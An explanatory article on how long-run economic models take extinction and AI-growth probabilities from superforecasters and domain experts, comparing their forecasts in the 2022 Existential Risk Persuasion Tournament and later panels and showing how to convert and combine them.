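# Superforecasters and domain experts as sources of probabilities for long-run economic models

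## What do long-run economic models need probabilities for, and who supplies them?

A long-run economic model calculates how a present decision changes human wellbeing over the next century or longer. Economists use such models to judge climate policy, spending on science and the arrival of new technologies. Many of the inputs, such as incomes, death rates and population, come from long historical records. But there is no such record for human extinction or for an economy transformed by artificial intelligence (AI), and a model's conclusion can depend on the probability of either.

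Modellers get the missing probabilities from people's judgment, mainly that of superforecasters and domain experts. Superforecasters are generalists with a record of accurate forecasts, mostly on questions that resolve within a year or two. Domain experts work professionally on the subject of the forecast, such as biosecurity, AI or economic growth. The two groups disagree, sometimes by a factor of ten or more. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that in a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median superforecaster put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 1% and the median domain expert put it at 6%.

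### The parts of a long-run model

In its simplest form the model is a sum. For each future year the modeller estimates how many people will be alive and how well off each of them will be, multiplies the two, gives the product a weight that shrinks with distance, and adds up the years:

V = Σ pᵗ · n(t) · u(t)

Here t counts years from today, n(t) is the number of people alive, u(t) is the wellbeing (economists say "utility") of each person, and p is a number slightly below 1. To judge a policy, the modeller calculates the sum with and without it. The difference is the policy's value, and terms that are the same in both sums cancel.

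Economic growth enters through u(t). A common choice is to have wellbeing rise with the logarithm of income, so doubling income adds the same amount whether a person starts poor or rich. *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (Clancy, 2023) weighs the benefits of faster science against the dangers of new biology. It uses u(t) = 2 + ln(yₜ/y₀), where y₀ is income today and yₜ is income in year t. A year of healthy life at today's income counts as 2, and doubling income adds ln 2, or about 0.69, roughly a third of that.

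Small differences in the weight p have large effects over a century. Wellbeing a hundred years from now counts for 13% of wellbeing today if p is 0.98, but 90% if p is 0.999. A model's conclusions about distant generations therefore depend heavily on which value the modeller picks, so the reasons for that choice matter.

Economists usually express the weight as a discount rate, the percentage by which value shrinks per year of delay. *Comparing Time Present with Time Future*, an article on discounting in climate economics, gives the textbook formula for costs and benefits in money, which divides the net benefit in year t by (1 + r)ᵗ, where r includes the terms δ + ηg. The term ηg reflects that people will probably be richer later, so an extra dollar will mean less to them; g is the growth rate of consumption per head, and η measures how fast the value of extra money falls. A model that sums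 wellbeing instead of money already accounts for this through the logarithm, which leaves only δ, the rate of pure time preference. It lowers the weight on future wellbeing simply because it is in the future.

### An extinction probability inside the discount rate

One justification for δ is impatience, since people prefer good things sooner. But it is hard to see why that should make a person born in 2100 count for less than one born in 2000, and Clancy finds few ethical reasons for such a discount. Another justification, which avoids this objection, is that the people of 2100 may never exist. Oxera's *A formula for success* (2020), a consultancy paper on the discount rate for public projects, lists this as "catastrophic risk", the probability that society will "fail to survive" a given year, whether from a meteorite or a political disaster.

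The best-known use of the idea is the Stern Review of 2006, a report on climate change that the economist Nicholas Stern wrote for the British government. Stern rejected impatience on ethical grounds and kept only the chance of extinction, which the Review set at 0.1% a year. At that rate, the chance of surviving 100 years is 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 0.905, so δ implies a chance of about 9.5% that humanity does not last the century. A reader who took δ for something like an interest rate could easily miss this forecast.

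The parameter also keeps the sum finite. Without discounting, a steady level of wellbeing adds up to infinity over an endless future, so policies can't be compared. With a yearly extinction risk of 0.1%, the same stream adds up to 1/0.001, or 1,000 years' worth. Halving the risk doubles the future's value. This calculation assumes that the risk never changes. At 0.1% a year, civilization has less than one chance in 20,000 of lasting another 10,000 years, which is about how long farming has existed. A modeller who thinks the risk might fall to almost nothing after a dangerous century would get a much longer expected future from the same starting figure.

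Clancy widens the idea by discounting for the yearly chance of leaving the present "epistemic regime", the period in which past trends still predict the effects of policy. Extinction, nuclear war or an AI-driven explosion of growth would each end the regime. If the policy under study changes neither the chance of leaving nor what happens afterwards, the years after the exit cancel out when comparing outcomes with and without the policy, so the modeller doesn't have to value them. But if faster science makes extinction more likely, those years no longer cancel, and the modeller needs to know how much the policy raises that probability and how much the lost future would have been worth.

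Both uses need an annual hazard, which is the probability that an event happens in a given year if it has not happened before. Growth forecasts also need probabilities. If AI might transform the economy, the modeller has at least two possible income paths and must decide how much weight to give each.

### Where superforecasters come from

The study of forecasting skill owes most to Philip Tetlock, who held his first forecasting tournament in 1984 while a political science professor at Berkeley. *Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) reports that the project eventually gathered about 29,000 predictions from 284 experts on topics such as the stability of multi-ethnic states and the growth of emerging markets. Tetlock published the results in his 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment*. The experts were overconfident and had trouble beating even simple statistical models.

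The book showed that experts forecasting in their own field struggled to outdo experts from other fields, and struggled to beat a simple extrapolation of past frequencies on leadership changes, policy changes and economic indicators. People often overstate this as proof that experts do no better than chance. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, a later study by Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues that revisited some of the same data, denies that the book showed this. Hickman notes in a footnote in *How Not To Predict The Future* (2024) that the book also did not compare experts with superforecasters, a label that did not yet exist.

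It came out of a second contest, in which the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), a research agency of the US intelligence services, paid five university teams from 2011 to compete at forecasting world events. One question, cited in *Mathematically aggregating experts’ predictions of possible futures*, was whether the Turkish government would release the Kurdish leader Abdullah Öcalan before 1 April 2013. IARPA ranked the teams by Brier score, the squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, where lower is better. The outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, so a 90% forecast scores 0.01 in the first case and 0.81 in the second.

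Tetlock's team, the Good Judgment Project, won. Its best method beat the simple average of untrained volunteers working alone by 60% and the other teams by 40%. Tetlock and colleagues estimate that better recruits, training and teamwork each added roughly 10%, and that the statistical method for combining forecasts added another 35%, so the margin doesn't measure the skill of superforecasters alone.

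The superforecasters were the top 2% of the project's forecasters each year, whom the organisers moved into elite teams. In the second year there were five teams of twelve. *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* reports that they kept their accuracy for two years running, over hundreds of questions, although some experts had predicted that they would slip back toward the average, as lucky winners do. This is good evidence that the skill is real, but it does not show that superforecasters are a separate kind of person, as the blog Slate Star Codex pointed out in a *Book Review* (2016) of Tetlock's popular account. Any group has a top 2%, and the data show no natural break at that line.

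It is also unclear how much of their skill the forecasters brought with them. *The psychology of intelligence analysis* (2015) found that the best forecasters were stronger at inductive reasoning, more open-minded and better informed about geopolitics, but they also had more training in probability and better teams. Tetlock and colleagues left open how well the "supers" would have done without that flattering label, or ordinary forecasters with it.

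The case for trusting superforecasters is that they have assigned probabilities to many uncertain events, and those probabilities have proved accurate when checked against the outcomes. However, IARPA's questions typically resolved within twelve months, and a good record on next year's elections may or may not carry over to forecasts for 2100.

### What makes someone a domain expert

There is no comparable test for domain experts. In the long-range study, Tetlock and colleagues would have liked something similar to a medical board examination, but they settled for what they call a cruder definition. Experts had to have postgraduate education in a relevant discipline and regard the topic as central to their professional identity. In one round, the researchers asked people to claim expertise only if they had written articles or other analyses on the subject. Eleven of 34 forecasters claimed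 expertise in nuclear proliferation.

In the 2022 tournament, two analysts classified each applicant using publication records and work histories, and a third settled disagreements. The resulting group was broader than the word "expert" may suggest. Bridget Williams and the Forecasting Research Institute report that the 14 specialists in biological risk included eight graduate students, four policy researchers, two medical doctors and one professor, with some holding more than one role. The organisers had recruited partly through organisations that work on existential risk, and Williams warns against treating the group as representative of the field. Readers of a claim about what domain experts think should therefore check which experts it refers to.

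Experts know how things work in their field. This matters for a technology that does not exist yet, because past frequencies are of little use. Someone who knows how hard it is to engineer a virus, and which obstacles are becoming easier to overcome, has information that a generalist lacks. But this knowledge does not produce good probabilities by itself. Hickman describes Marc Koehler, a former US diplomat with years of work on China, who became a superforecaster through his forecasts on other topics. He did badly on China and better on Africa, on which he had never worked. This is one anecdote, but many superforecasters with a specialism report the same thing. Experts may also have a professional stake in their subject being important, which would push their estimates of danger upward.

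The little direct evidence on longer horizons doesn't consistently favour either side. Tetlock and colleagues found that, over periods of up to 25 years, specialists forecast nuclear proliferation more accurately than generalists but did no better on changes to national borders. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found superforecasters and domain experts about equally accurate overall on the 2022 tournament's questions that had resolved by mid-2025.

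### From a century's probability to a yearly hazard

Forecasters usually give a probability for a whole period, such as "by 2100", while the model runs year by year. The conversion follows from the fact that surviving T years means surviving each of them in turn. If the hazard is h every year, the chance of surviving all T years is (1 − h)ᵀ. Set this equal to 1 − P, where P is the probability for the whole period, and solve:

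h = 1 − (1 − P)^(1/T)

The median superforecaster's 1% chance of extinction between 2022 and 2100 is equivalent to a hazard of about 0.013% a year, and the median domain expert's 6% is equivalent to about 0.079%. The Stern Review's 0.1% a year is higher than both, and amounts to a 7.5% chance of extinction over the same 78 years.

Dividing P by T would have given almost the same answers here because the probabilities are small, but it would be inaccurate for larger ones. Tetlock and colleagues give the example of a 1% yearly chance of nuclear war, which comes to 63.4% over a century. Adding the yearly figures would give 100%, and averaging them would give 1%. The formula assumes for convenience that the hazard is the same every year, which the forecasters did not say.

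### Median, mean, odds and expected value

The figures of 1% and 6% are medians, meaning the middle forecast when all the forecasts are ranked from lowest to highest. If five people put the chance of extinction at 0.01%, 0.1%, 1%, 5% and 30%, the median is 1%, and it would stay at 1% even if the most worried person moved from 30% to 60%.

The mean is the sum of the forecasts divided by their number. For these five people it is 7.2%, and the same change of mind raises it to 13.2%. When most forecasts are tiny and a few are large, the large ones mostly determine the mean.

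The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it does not, or p/(1 − p). A probability of 1% is odds of 1 to 99, and 6% is about 1 to 16. Odds are useful because percentage points can mislead near zero. A one-point rise from 50% to 51% hardly changes the odds, but a one-point rise from 0.01% to 1.01% multiplies them by about a hundred.

Long-run models work with expected value, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value times its probability. This is a reason to use the mean of the forecasts rather than the median. A modeller who thought each of the five forecasters equally likely to be right would multiply by the mean, 7.2%, not the median, 1%.

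A population-year is the wellbeing of everyone now alive over one year. If the future is worth 1,000 population-years, one year's extinction risk is an expected loss of 0.13 population-years under the superforecasters' hazard estimate and 0.79 under the domain experts'. A policy that removed that year's risk but reduced wellbeing by half a population-year would therefore be worthwhile under the experts' estimate but not under the superforecasters'.

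## How far apart are the two groups on catastrophe and extinction?

The fullest comparison comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which produced the extinction estimates of 1% and 6%. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) ran it from June to October 2022 with 169 participants. The gap between the two groups varies widely by cause. They agree almost exactly on some causes and differ by a factor of a hundred on one.

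### How the tournament worked

FRI's publications give different counts of the superforecasters and experts who took part. Rose Hadshar's summary of the AI results, written with the institute, lists 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. Williams, in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*, lists 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. Williams must be right, because Hadshar's tables include answers from 88 superforecasters.

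Ezra Karger, an economist who helped run the tournament, explained the recruitment in an interview with Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. FRI wrote to academic labs, companies and think tanks, and asked its professional contacts to pass the invitation on. About 500 people applied. Karger calls the experts a convenience sample, people who were reachable and willing to give four months to the project. About 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of effective altruism, a movement with a strong interest in extinction risk, compared with 9% of the superforecasters.

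The tournament had four stages. Participants first forecast alone. They then revised their forecasts in teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts. In the third stage, FRI merged the teams so that the two groups had to argue with each other. In the fourth, each team looked at other teams' forecasts and could revise again. FRI asked for written reasons throughout and collected more than five million words.

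Every participant had to answer the main questions on catastrophe and extinction, usually for 2030, 2050 and 2100. A catastrophe kills more than 10% of humanity within five years. Extinction means fewer than 5,000 people remain. Each participant also received a random selection from 45 shorter-run questions.

It is hard to pay people for accuracy on questions that won't be resolved until 2100, and impossible if humanity goes extinct. FRI set money aside for accurate short-run forecasts, to be paid in 2024 and 2030, and gave prizes to people whose teammates found their arguments most useful. For the long-run questions it used "reciprocal scoring", which paid forecasters more the closer they came to predicting what the superforecasters and the experts would say. Forecasters also stated their own beliefs, which earned no payment, and the headline medians come mainly from these.

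### The medians by cause

The table gives each group's median probability for 2100 and the ratio of the experts' figure to the superforecasters'. In the rows for single causes, the experts are specialists in that subject. The experts' figure for nuclear catastrophe, about 8%, is inferred from *How Likely Is A Catastrophe Or Extinction Level Event?* (2023), a blog post on the results, which reports that experts thought an AI catastrophe 50% more likely than a nuclear one.

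| Cause | Catastrophe: superforecasters | Catastrophe: experts | Ratio | Extinction: superforecasters | Extinction: experts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All causes | 9% | 20% | 2.2 | 1% | 6% | 6 |
| AI | 2.13% | 12% | 5.6 | 0.38% | 3% | 7.9 |
| Nuclear war | 4% | about 8% | about 2 | 0.074% | 0.55% | 7.4 |
| Engineered pathogens | 0.8% | 3% | 3.8 | 0.01% | 1% | 100 |
| Natural pathogens | 1% | 0.85% | 0.9 | 0.0018% | 0.01% | 5.6 |

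The rows for single causes don't add up to the row for all causes, because FRI asked about total risk separately and medians need not add up. For extinction, the superforecasters' figures for the listed causes sum to less than 0.5%, but their figure for total risk is 1%. A modeller who added up the separate causes would get about half the total that superforecasters gave directly.

The largest gap in percentage points is on AI catastrophe, where the experts' estimate is almost ten points higher than the superforecasters'. The ratio between the two groups' estimates matters more for a model that multiplies a probability by a loss, and it is largest for extinction from engineered pathogens. However, that comparison is one of the least reliable in the table because only seven biological-risk experts answered the final survey.

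On some risks, the experts were no more pessimistic than the superforecasters. The superforecasters' median for extinction from natural causes other than disease, such as asteroids, was 0.0043%, and the experts' was about 0.004%. The superforecasters gave a slightly higher chance than the experts of a natural pandemic killing a tenth of humanity. Williams, in a companion post on the tournament's other questions, reports that both groups saw about a 6% chance of a worldwide crop failure by 2100, with production falling by at least 70% within three years.

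The table also allows a rough separation of two disagreements: how likely a catastrophe is, and how likely a catastrophe is to finish everyone off. Dividing the extinction medians by the catastrophe medians gives the second probability. (This is only approximate, since the middle forecaster on one question may not be the middle forecaster on the other.)

For AI, superforecasters' figures imply that about 18% of catastrophes end in extinction, and experts' figures imply 25%, so the groups mostly disagree about whether a catastrophe will happen. For engineered pathogens, they mostly disagree about whether a catastrophe would lead to extinction. Their probabilities of catastrophe are within a factor of four, but superforecasters' figures imply that one in 80 such catastrophes ends in extinction, while experts' figures imply one in three. Switching from one group's pathogen estimates to the other's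 would therefore have a moderate effect on a model that counts pandemic deaths but a very large effect on one that counts lost future generations.

### The gap at different dates

The groups are furthest apart, in ratio terms, on the near future. Hadshar gives these medians for AI:

| By | Catastrophe: superforecasters | Catastrophe: experts | Ratio | Extinction: superforecasters | Extinction: experts | Ratio |
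|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.01% | 0.35% | 35 | 0.0001% | 0.02% | 200 |
| 2050 | 0.73% | 5% | 6.8 | 0.03% | 1.1% | 37 |
| 2100 | 2.13% | 12% | 5.6 | 0.38% | 3% | 7.9 |

A constant annual hazard from 2022 onwards fits the experts' extinction forecasts fairly well. Their medians imply about 0.04% a year up to 2050 and about the same from 2050 to 2100. The superforecasters' medians imply about 0.001% a year up to 2050 and 0.007% afterwards. Spreading their total of 0.38% evenly over the century would overstate the risk they saw in the first three decades, and a model with any discounting gives those decades the most weight.

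FRI also asked when humanity would die out. The median superforecaster said the year 15,000, and the median expert said 6261. Both groups were extremely uncertain, with 90% intervals from 2250 to the year 1,640,000 for superforecasters and from 2080 to 4,750,000 for experts. The superforecasters expected about 500 billion more people to be born, and the experts expected 135 billion. The experts therefore saw a greater risk of extinction but expected fewer future people, and in a long-run model these two differences have opposite effects on the expected loss from extinction.

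### Spread within the groups

Individual forecasts vary too widely for the two medians to represent a settled view within each group. *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions*, an analysis of the tournament's data, pools all participants and reports their forecasts as yearly risks. Converted back to probabilities of extinction by 2100, the 5th percentile for extinction from any cause is about 0.001% and the 95th percentile is about 49%. The range for AI extinction is proportionally wider, from roughly 0.0001% to 37%.

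These figures exclude people who answered exactly zero. Five participants, all superforecasters, gave zero for total extinction risk. That answer is hard to defend, since nobody can rule out extinction completely, and it is surprising from people chosen for their skill with probabilities.

The two groups' forecasts also overlap. Five AI experts were in the top fifth of their group at predicting other people's answers, and their median probability of AI extinction was 0.24%, compared with 0.38% for superforecasters and 3% for AI experts as a whole. Five people are too few to support a strong conclusion, but their answers show that some AI experts gave low probabilities.

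Small changes in who answers can also move the medians. The median tournament forecast of AI extinction was 0.38% for all 88 superforecasters but 0.225% for the 78 who completed a survey after the tournament, so the second decimal place of "0.38%" means very little. The corresponding medians for AI experts were 3% and 2%. Among those who completed the survey, the experts' median was still about nine times the superforecasters'.

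### Four months of argument

The tournament's organisers hoped that experts and superforecasters would learn from each other. In their journal article on the results, *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) conclude that neither group materially changed the other's views.

The biggest apparent exception is human extinction from AI by 2100. Before any discussion, the median AI expert put the probability at 6% and the median superforecaster put it at 0.5%. By the end, the medians were 3% and 0.38%. The gap in percentage points had halved, but the experts' median was still about eight times the superforecasters', down from twelve times.

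Even this may overstate how much the experts were persuaded. According to a comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement, 51% of experts dropped out, compared with 19% of superforecasters. If the more worried experts were more likely to leave, their median would fall without anyone changing their mind. Karger doubts that the dropouts distort the final numbers much, but considers them a serious problem for measuring change.

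The gap grew on engineered pathogens. Superforecasters' estimate of the extinction risk fell about tenfold between the pre- and post-tournament surveys, while the experts' estimate rose slightly. Participants had not debated this question directly because FRI kept it out of the team discussions, fearing that they might write down dangerous ideas.

The two groups' failure to agree may partly reflect the format, which was poor for changing minds. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was more worried about AI than most, complained that the organisers had spread the discussion too thinly over 59 questions. *The Extinction Tournament*, an Astral Codex Ten blog post that quotes McCluskey at length, reports that FRI went back to a few participants in May 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, and found that most had not changed their forecasts.

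For a later study, *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) chose 22 participants because they disagreed. The worried participants, all domain experts, put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%. Karger says that they spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours on the subject and mostly came to understand each other's arguments, but hardly converged. Because FRI picked people from the extremes, the larger gap doesn't show that the two professions had drifted apart.

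### What newer panels have found

The XPT forecasts are now four years old, and AI has changed more than any other subject in the tournament. FRI's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) provides more recent forecasts. Each month it surveys superforecasters, the general public, and experts including computer scientists, economists and technologists (*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025).

In May and June 2026, FRI asked the panel about an AI catastrophe, using the XPT's threshold of 10% of humanity dying. FRI's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports a median expert forecast for 2100 of 2% if AI progresses slowly up to 2030 and 10% if it progresses rapidly. In the slow scenario AI remains a capable assistant, while in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks.

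The XPT's AI experts gave 12% with no condition attached. The newer panel gave a lower probability even when told to assume very fast progress. The two panels are made up of different people, and the XPT's recruiting through existential-risk organisations could easily account for the difference, so the lower figure doesn't show that experts have become less worried.

The comparison is less reassuring for the near term. When 2030 was eight years away, the XPT's AI experts put the chance of an AI catastrophe by that year at 0.35%. With only four years left, LEAP's experts put it at 0.08% under slow progress and 1% under rapid progress.

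FRI's summary gives these catastrophe medians for experts only, so it doesn't show whether the gap with superforecasters has closed. It does give both groups' forecasts for a smaller disaster, in which AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage. The median superforecaster put the chance of this by 2050 at 70%, and the median expert at 62%. Superforecasters evidently expect AI to cause serious harm, and their scepticism in 2022 was about harm that would kill hundreds of millions of people or everyone.

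The groups have moved closer on how soon powerful AI will arrive. In the XPT, experts expected an advanced AI system by 2046 and superforecasters by 2060. In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) asked about artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as AI that outperforms a highly skilled professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. FRI's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that both groups gave an 80% chance that most panelists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. Because the two surveys used different definitions, we can't tell from these years whether either group's timeline has shortened since 2022, but superforecasters no longer expect a later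 date than experts.

They have also converged on how much AI will matter. FRI asked panelists to rate AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-point scale, on which credit cards are a 7 and electricity is an 8. Between summer 2025 and spring 2026, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, which cut the difference by about half. This agreement may not carry over to extinction. In the XPT, the two groups had fairly similar expectations of AI's capabilities, but their probabilities that AI would cause human extinction differed about eightfold.

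There is less sign of convergence on nuclear war. The XPT had only about ten nuclear experts, so FRI and Open Nuclear Network, a group that works to prevent nuclear conflict, surveyed many more for a study published in October 2024. *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*, a summary of the results, gives the experts' probability of a nuclear catastrophe by 2045 as 5% and describes the superforecasters' estimate as significantly lower.

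The two groups in the nuclear study also disagreed about policy. Experts thought that regular reviews of the safeguards against accidental launch would cut the risk by 20%, while superforecasters thought 10%. This compounds their disagreement about the starting risk, because the value of a safety measure depends on that risk multiplied by the share the measure removes, and the experts gave higher figures for both.

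FRI reports the most agreement on biological risk. In its recent work on AI-enabled biological and cyber risks, it describes superforecasters and experts as relatively aligned. The XPT shows that people can agree about particular dangers and still disagree widely about whether any of them could end humanity. Despite the hundredfold gap on engineered pathogens, the two groups gave similar forecasts of how many times a pathogen would escape from a laboratory and kill at least 1,000 people by 2050. The median expert expected 0.5 such events and the median superforecaster 0.68.

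### Why individual statements are not a sample

Public debate about AI risk relies much more on individuals than on panels, and the individuals who get the most attention tend to give higher probabilities. In his 2020 book *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe within a century at one in six, with AI contributing 10 percentage points. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, gave a 33% chance of extinction from AI, then lowered it to 20–25% after considering the XPT's results. Most forecasts by LEAP's panelists also put the pace and effects of AI far below what the heads of AI companies have warned of.

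There are also low estimates. Hadshar's list of published forecasts includes one of 0.0005% for extinction from AI by 2120, by a writer named Fodor. Someone collecting quotations could support almost any conclusion by choosing whom to quote, and averaging the quotations would not help, because they were not drawn from a defined population by a set rule. Nobody knows how many AI researchers have a probability in mind but have never published it, or how many have never thought about the question. Journalists also have more reason to report a researcher who fears extinction than one who does not expect it.

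The statements often refer to different things, too. Ord's "existential catastrophe" includes permanently losing humanity's potential, which could happen with billions of people still alive. People can also hold opposite attitudes while giving the same number. Karger recalls an interview in which Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, said she was optimistic about AI and put the chance of extinction at about 15%. That is five times the median forecast of the XPT's AI experts, who are described as pessimistic.

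Panels also have selection problems. Three superforecasters told Karger they would not join the XPT because they thought the experts were wrong about the risks, and some of the most worried experts may have been too busy trying to reduce those risks to join. But everyone on a panel answers the same question, including people who would never have made a headline. A modeller can reasonably use Ord's 10% to test whether a conclusion holds under a high estimate of AI risk, but averaging it with the panels' medians would give one philosopher as much weight as dozens of forecasters.

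## How far apart are they on AI-driven economic growth?

Superforecasters and experts also disagree about how likely the economy is to grow far faster than it does now. Participants in the XPT estimated the probability that world GDP would grow by more than 15% in at least one year before 2100. Hadshar gives medians of 2.75% for superforecasters and 19% for experts. The experts' median is about seven times higher, a gap nearly as wide as the one on extinction from AI.

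An economy growing at 2.5% a year doubles in 28 years, while one growing at 15% doubles in five. In FRI's follow-up survey, which also asked about 2070, GDP had to exceed its previous peak by 15%, so a rebound from a slump would not count as 15% growth.

Hadshar's 19% pools all the tournament's experts, because few AI specialists answered. About two-thirds of the experts worked on AI or on existential risk in general, and the rest came from other fields. The 19% is therefore not a forecast by economists, who might seem the obvious people to ask about growth.

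A yes-or-no question also leaves most of a growth forecast unspecified. Someone who gives 15% growth a 3% chance might otherwise expect growth of 1% or 6%, and a long-run model needs that figure as an input.

### Growth forecasts under three AI scenarios

A more recent study, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026), collected forecasts of the growth rates themselves. It surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI specialists, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the American public between October 2025 and February 2026. The AI specialists were 27 people from AI companies and 25 policy researchers, mostly from think tanks. The survey took about eight hours to complete, and its economic questions were about the United States.

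The researchers contacted 4,866 experts, and 147 (about 3%) finished, compared with 38 of 54 superforecasters. Only two of the 69 economists came from the list of Nobel laureates and other well-known names. The economists who answered were younger and more often European than those invited, so the researchers gave extra weight to experienced and North American respondents.

Everyone read three descriptions of what AI could do by the end of 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a useful assistant that can handle about half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person a day. In the moderate scenario, it can handle almost all such jobs of up to five days, and driverless taxis can go anywhere a human driver can. In the rapid scenario, no freelance programmer can outperform AI, automated researchers do years of work in months or days, and robots can do the dishes in any home in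 the world faster than most people.

A capability counts only if AI is about as cheap and reliable as a human professional. The scenarios describe what AI can do but don't specify how widely firms use it, since regulation or slow adoption could limit its use.

Respondents then gave the probability that a panel of experts, looking back from the end of 2030, would pick each scenario as the best match. On average, economists gave the rapid scenario 14.0%, AI specialists 16.1%, superforecasters 12.6% and the public 18.1%. These averages are close by the standards of the XPT.

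The researchers asked for two kinds of economic forecast. An unconditional forecast is what a person expects after allowing for every way AI and the rest of the world might develop. A conditional forecast is what the person would expect if a particular scenario came true. Someone can think rapid AI progress very unlikely and still predict that it would cause enormous growth.

The table shows the median forecasts of annual GDP growth. "2030" and "2050" each mean the average over the five years to the start of that year.

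| Group | 2030, unconditional | 2050, unconditional | 2030, if rapid | 2050, if rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 2.5% | 3.3% | 3.5% |
| AI specialists | 2.5% | 3.0% | 3.7% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 2.5% | 3.7% | 4.0% |
| General public | 2.4% | 3.0% | 3.5% | 4.5% |

The groups' growth forecasts for 2030 are almost identical, and close to the 2.4% that the US economy averaged over the previous five years. Both groups may still expect AI to raise growth, because official forecasters expect it to slow as the population ages. Karger and colleagues found two comparable long-term forecasts, of 1.3% and 1.6% for the late 2040s, so economists who forecast 2.5% are about a percentage point more optimistic.

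These medians are consistent with the XPT's answers on 15% growth. A forecaster can give a median of 2.5% and still see a one-in-five chance of 15% growth in some year before 2100. The XPT question also covered the whole world and any single year, whereas these medians are forecasts of five-year averages for one country.

### Economists and AI specialists

A forecast of AI-driven growth draws on both AI and economics, and few people are expert in both, so it matters whether a modeller asks AI specialists or economists. Under the rapid scenario, AI specialists expect 5.3% growth in 2050 and economists expect 3.5%. Superforecasters expect 4.0%, which is closer to the economists' forecast.

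In the XPT, experts consistently saw more chance of upheaval from AI than superforecasters did. On growth, that pattern holds only for AI specialists. The economists in this survey had a slightly more conservative median than the superforecasters, but only after the researchers reweighted the economists' answers. Before that, both medians were 4.0%.

A second sample, FRI's expert panel LEAP, suggests the same caution. It answered a shorter version of the survey in February 2026. Under rapid progress, its economists forecast 4.0% growth in 2050, its superforecasters 3.4% and its AI specialists 6.0%. Economists were above superforecasters, the reverse of their order in the first sample, and AI specialists were again well above both. The paper's abstract pools economists with AI specialists and reports that "experts" expect around 4%, which describes neither group well.

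LEAP's members also thought rapid progress more likely, with a median probability of 20% for economists and 15% for superforecasters, compared with 10% for both groups in the main study. Expectations may have been rising, since LEAP's members answered near the end of the main study's five-month run, but the difference could also be because the two samples contain different people.

### What happens to work

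The groups differ less in their forecasts of the labour force participation rate, the share of people aged 16 and over who have a job or are looking for one (excluding the armed forces and people in institutions such as prisons). The rate was 62.6% at the start of 2025.

| Group | 2030, unconditional | 2050, unconditional | 2030, if rapid | 2050, if rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 61.0% | 58.3% | 59.3% | 55.0% |
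| AI specialists | 61.3% | 59.7% | 60.0% | 54.0% |
| Superforecasters | 62.0% | 58.2% | 59.0% | 54.6% |
| General public | 62.0% | 60.0% | 60.2% | 58.0% |

Some of the decline comes from ageing, so Karger and colleagues estimate AI's effect by comparing the economists' forecasts of 55.0% under rapid progress and 59.2% under slow progress. For about 270 million people, the gap of 4.2 percentage points means roughly 11 million fewer workers, which the paper rounds to 10 million. This estimate is rough because a world of rapid AI progress would probably differ from a slow one in other ways too.

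The superforecasters' overall median of 54.6% for participation in 2050 poorly describes the ten who expected growth of at least 5% by 2030 under the rapid scenario. Their median was 30%, so they foresee an economy in which most adults do not work. The median of the 22 who expected slower growth was 59%.

### Combining the scenarios

Weighting each scenario's growth rate by its probability turns the conditional forecasts into a single expected growth rate. These are the figures for 2050, with mean probabilities and median growth rates:

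| Scenario | Economists: probability | Economists: growth | AI specialists: probability | AI specialists: growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 38.6% | 2.0% | 38.1% | 2.6% |
| Moderate | 47.4% | 2.8% | 45.9% | 4.0% |
| Rapid | 14.0% | 3.5% | 16.1% | 5.3% |

For the economists the sum is

0.386 × 2.0% + 0.474 × 2.8% + 0.140 × 3.5% ≈ 2.6%

This is close to the 2.5% they gave directly. Economists can expect both impressive AI and ordinary growth because their three growth rates are so close together. They give a 61% chance to moderate or rapid progress, but the probabilities hardly affect their overall growth forecast.

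The same calculation gives 3.7% for the AI specialists, compared with the 3.0% they gave directly. Medians from separate questions need not be exactly consistent, so the 3.7% is approximate.

Almost all of the gap between the economists' 2.6% and the AI specialists' 3.7% comes from disagreement about what AI would do to the economy. If the economists keep their own growth rates but adopt the specialists' probabilities for AI progress, their result stays at 2.6%. If they keep their probabilities but adopt the specialists' growth rates, it rises to 3.6%. Even an economist who was certain of rapid progress would only get to 3.5%.

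### Is the disagreement about AI or about the economy?

The economist Tom Cunningham argued in 2025 that forecasters disagree mostly about how fast AI will advance and broadly agree on the economics. Karger and colleagues tested this and reached the opposite conclusion.

They fitted a probability distribution to each person's forecasts, pooled the distributions within each group, and then split up the variance, a measure of how widely the possible growth rates spread. In symbols, with Y for growth, R for whether progress is rapid and I for the individual forecaster:

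Var(Y) = E[Var(Y | R, I)] + E[Var(E[Y | R, I] | R)] + Var(E[Y | R])

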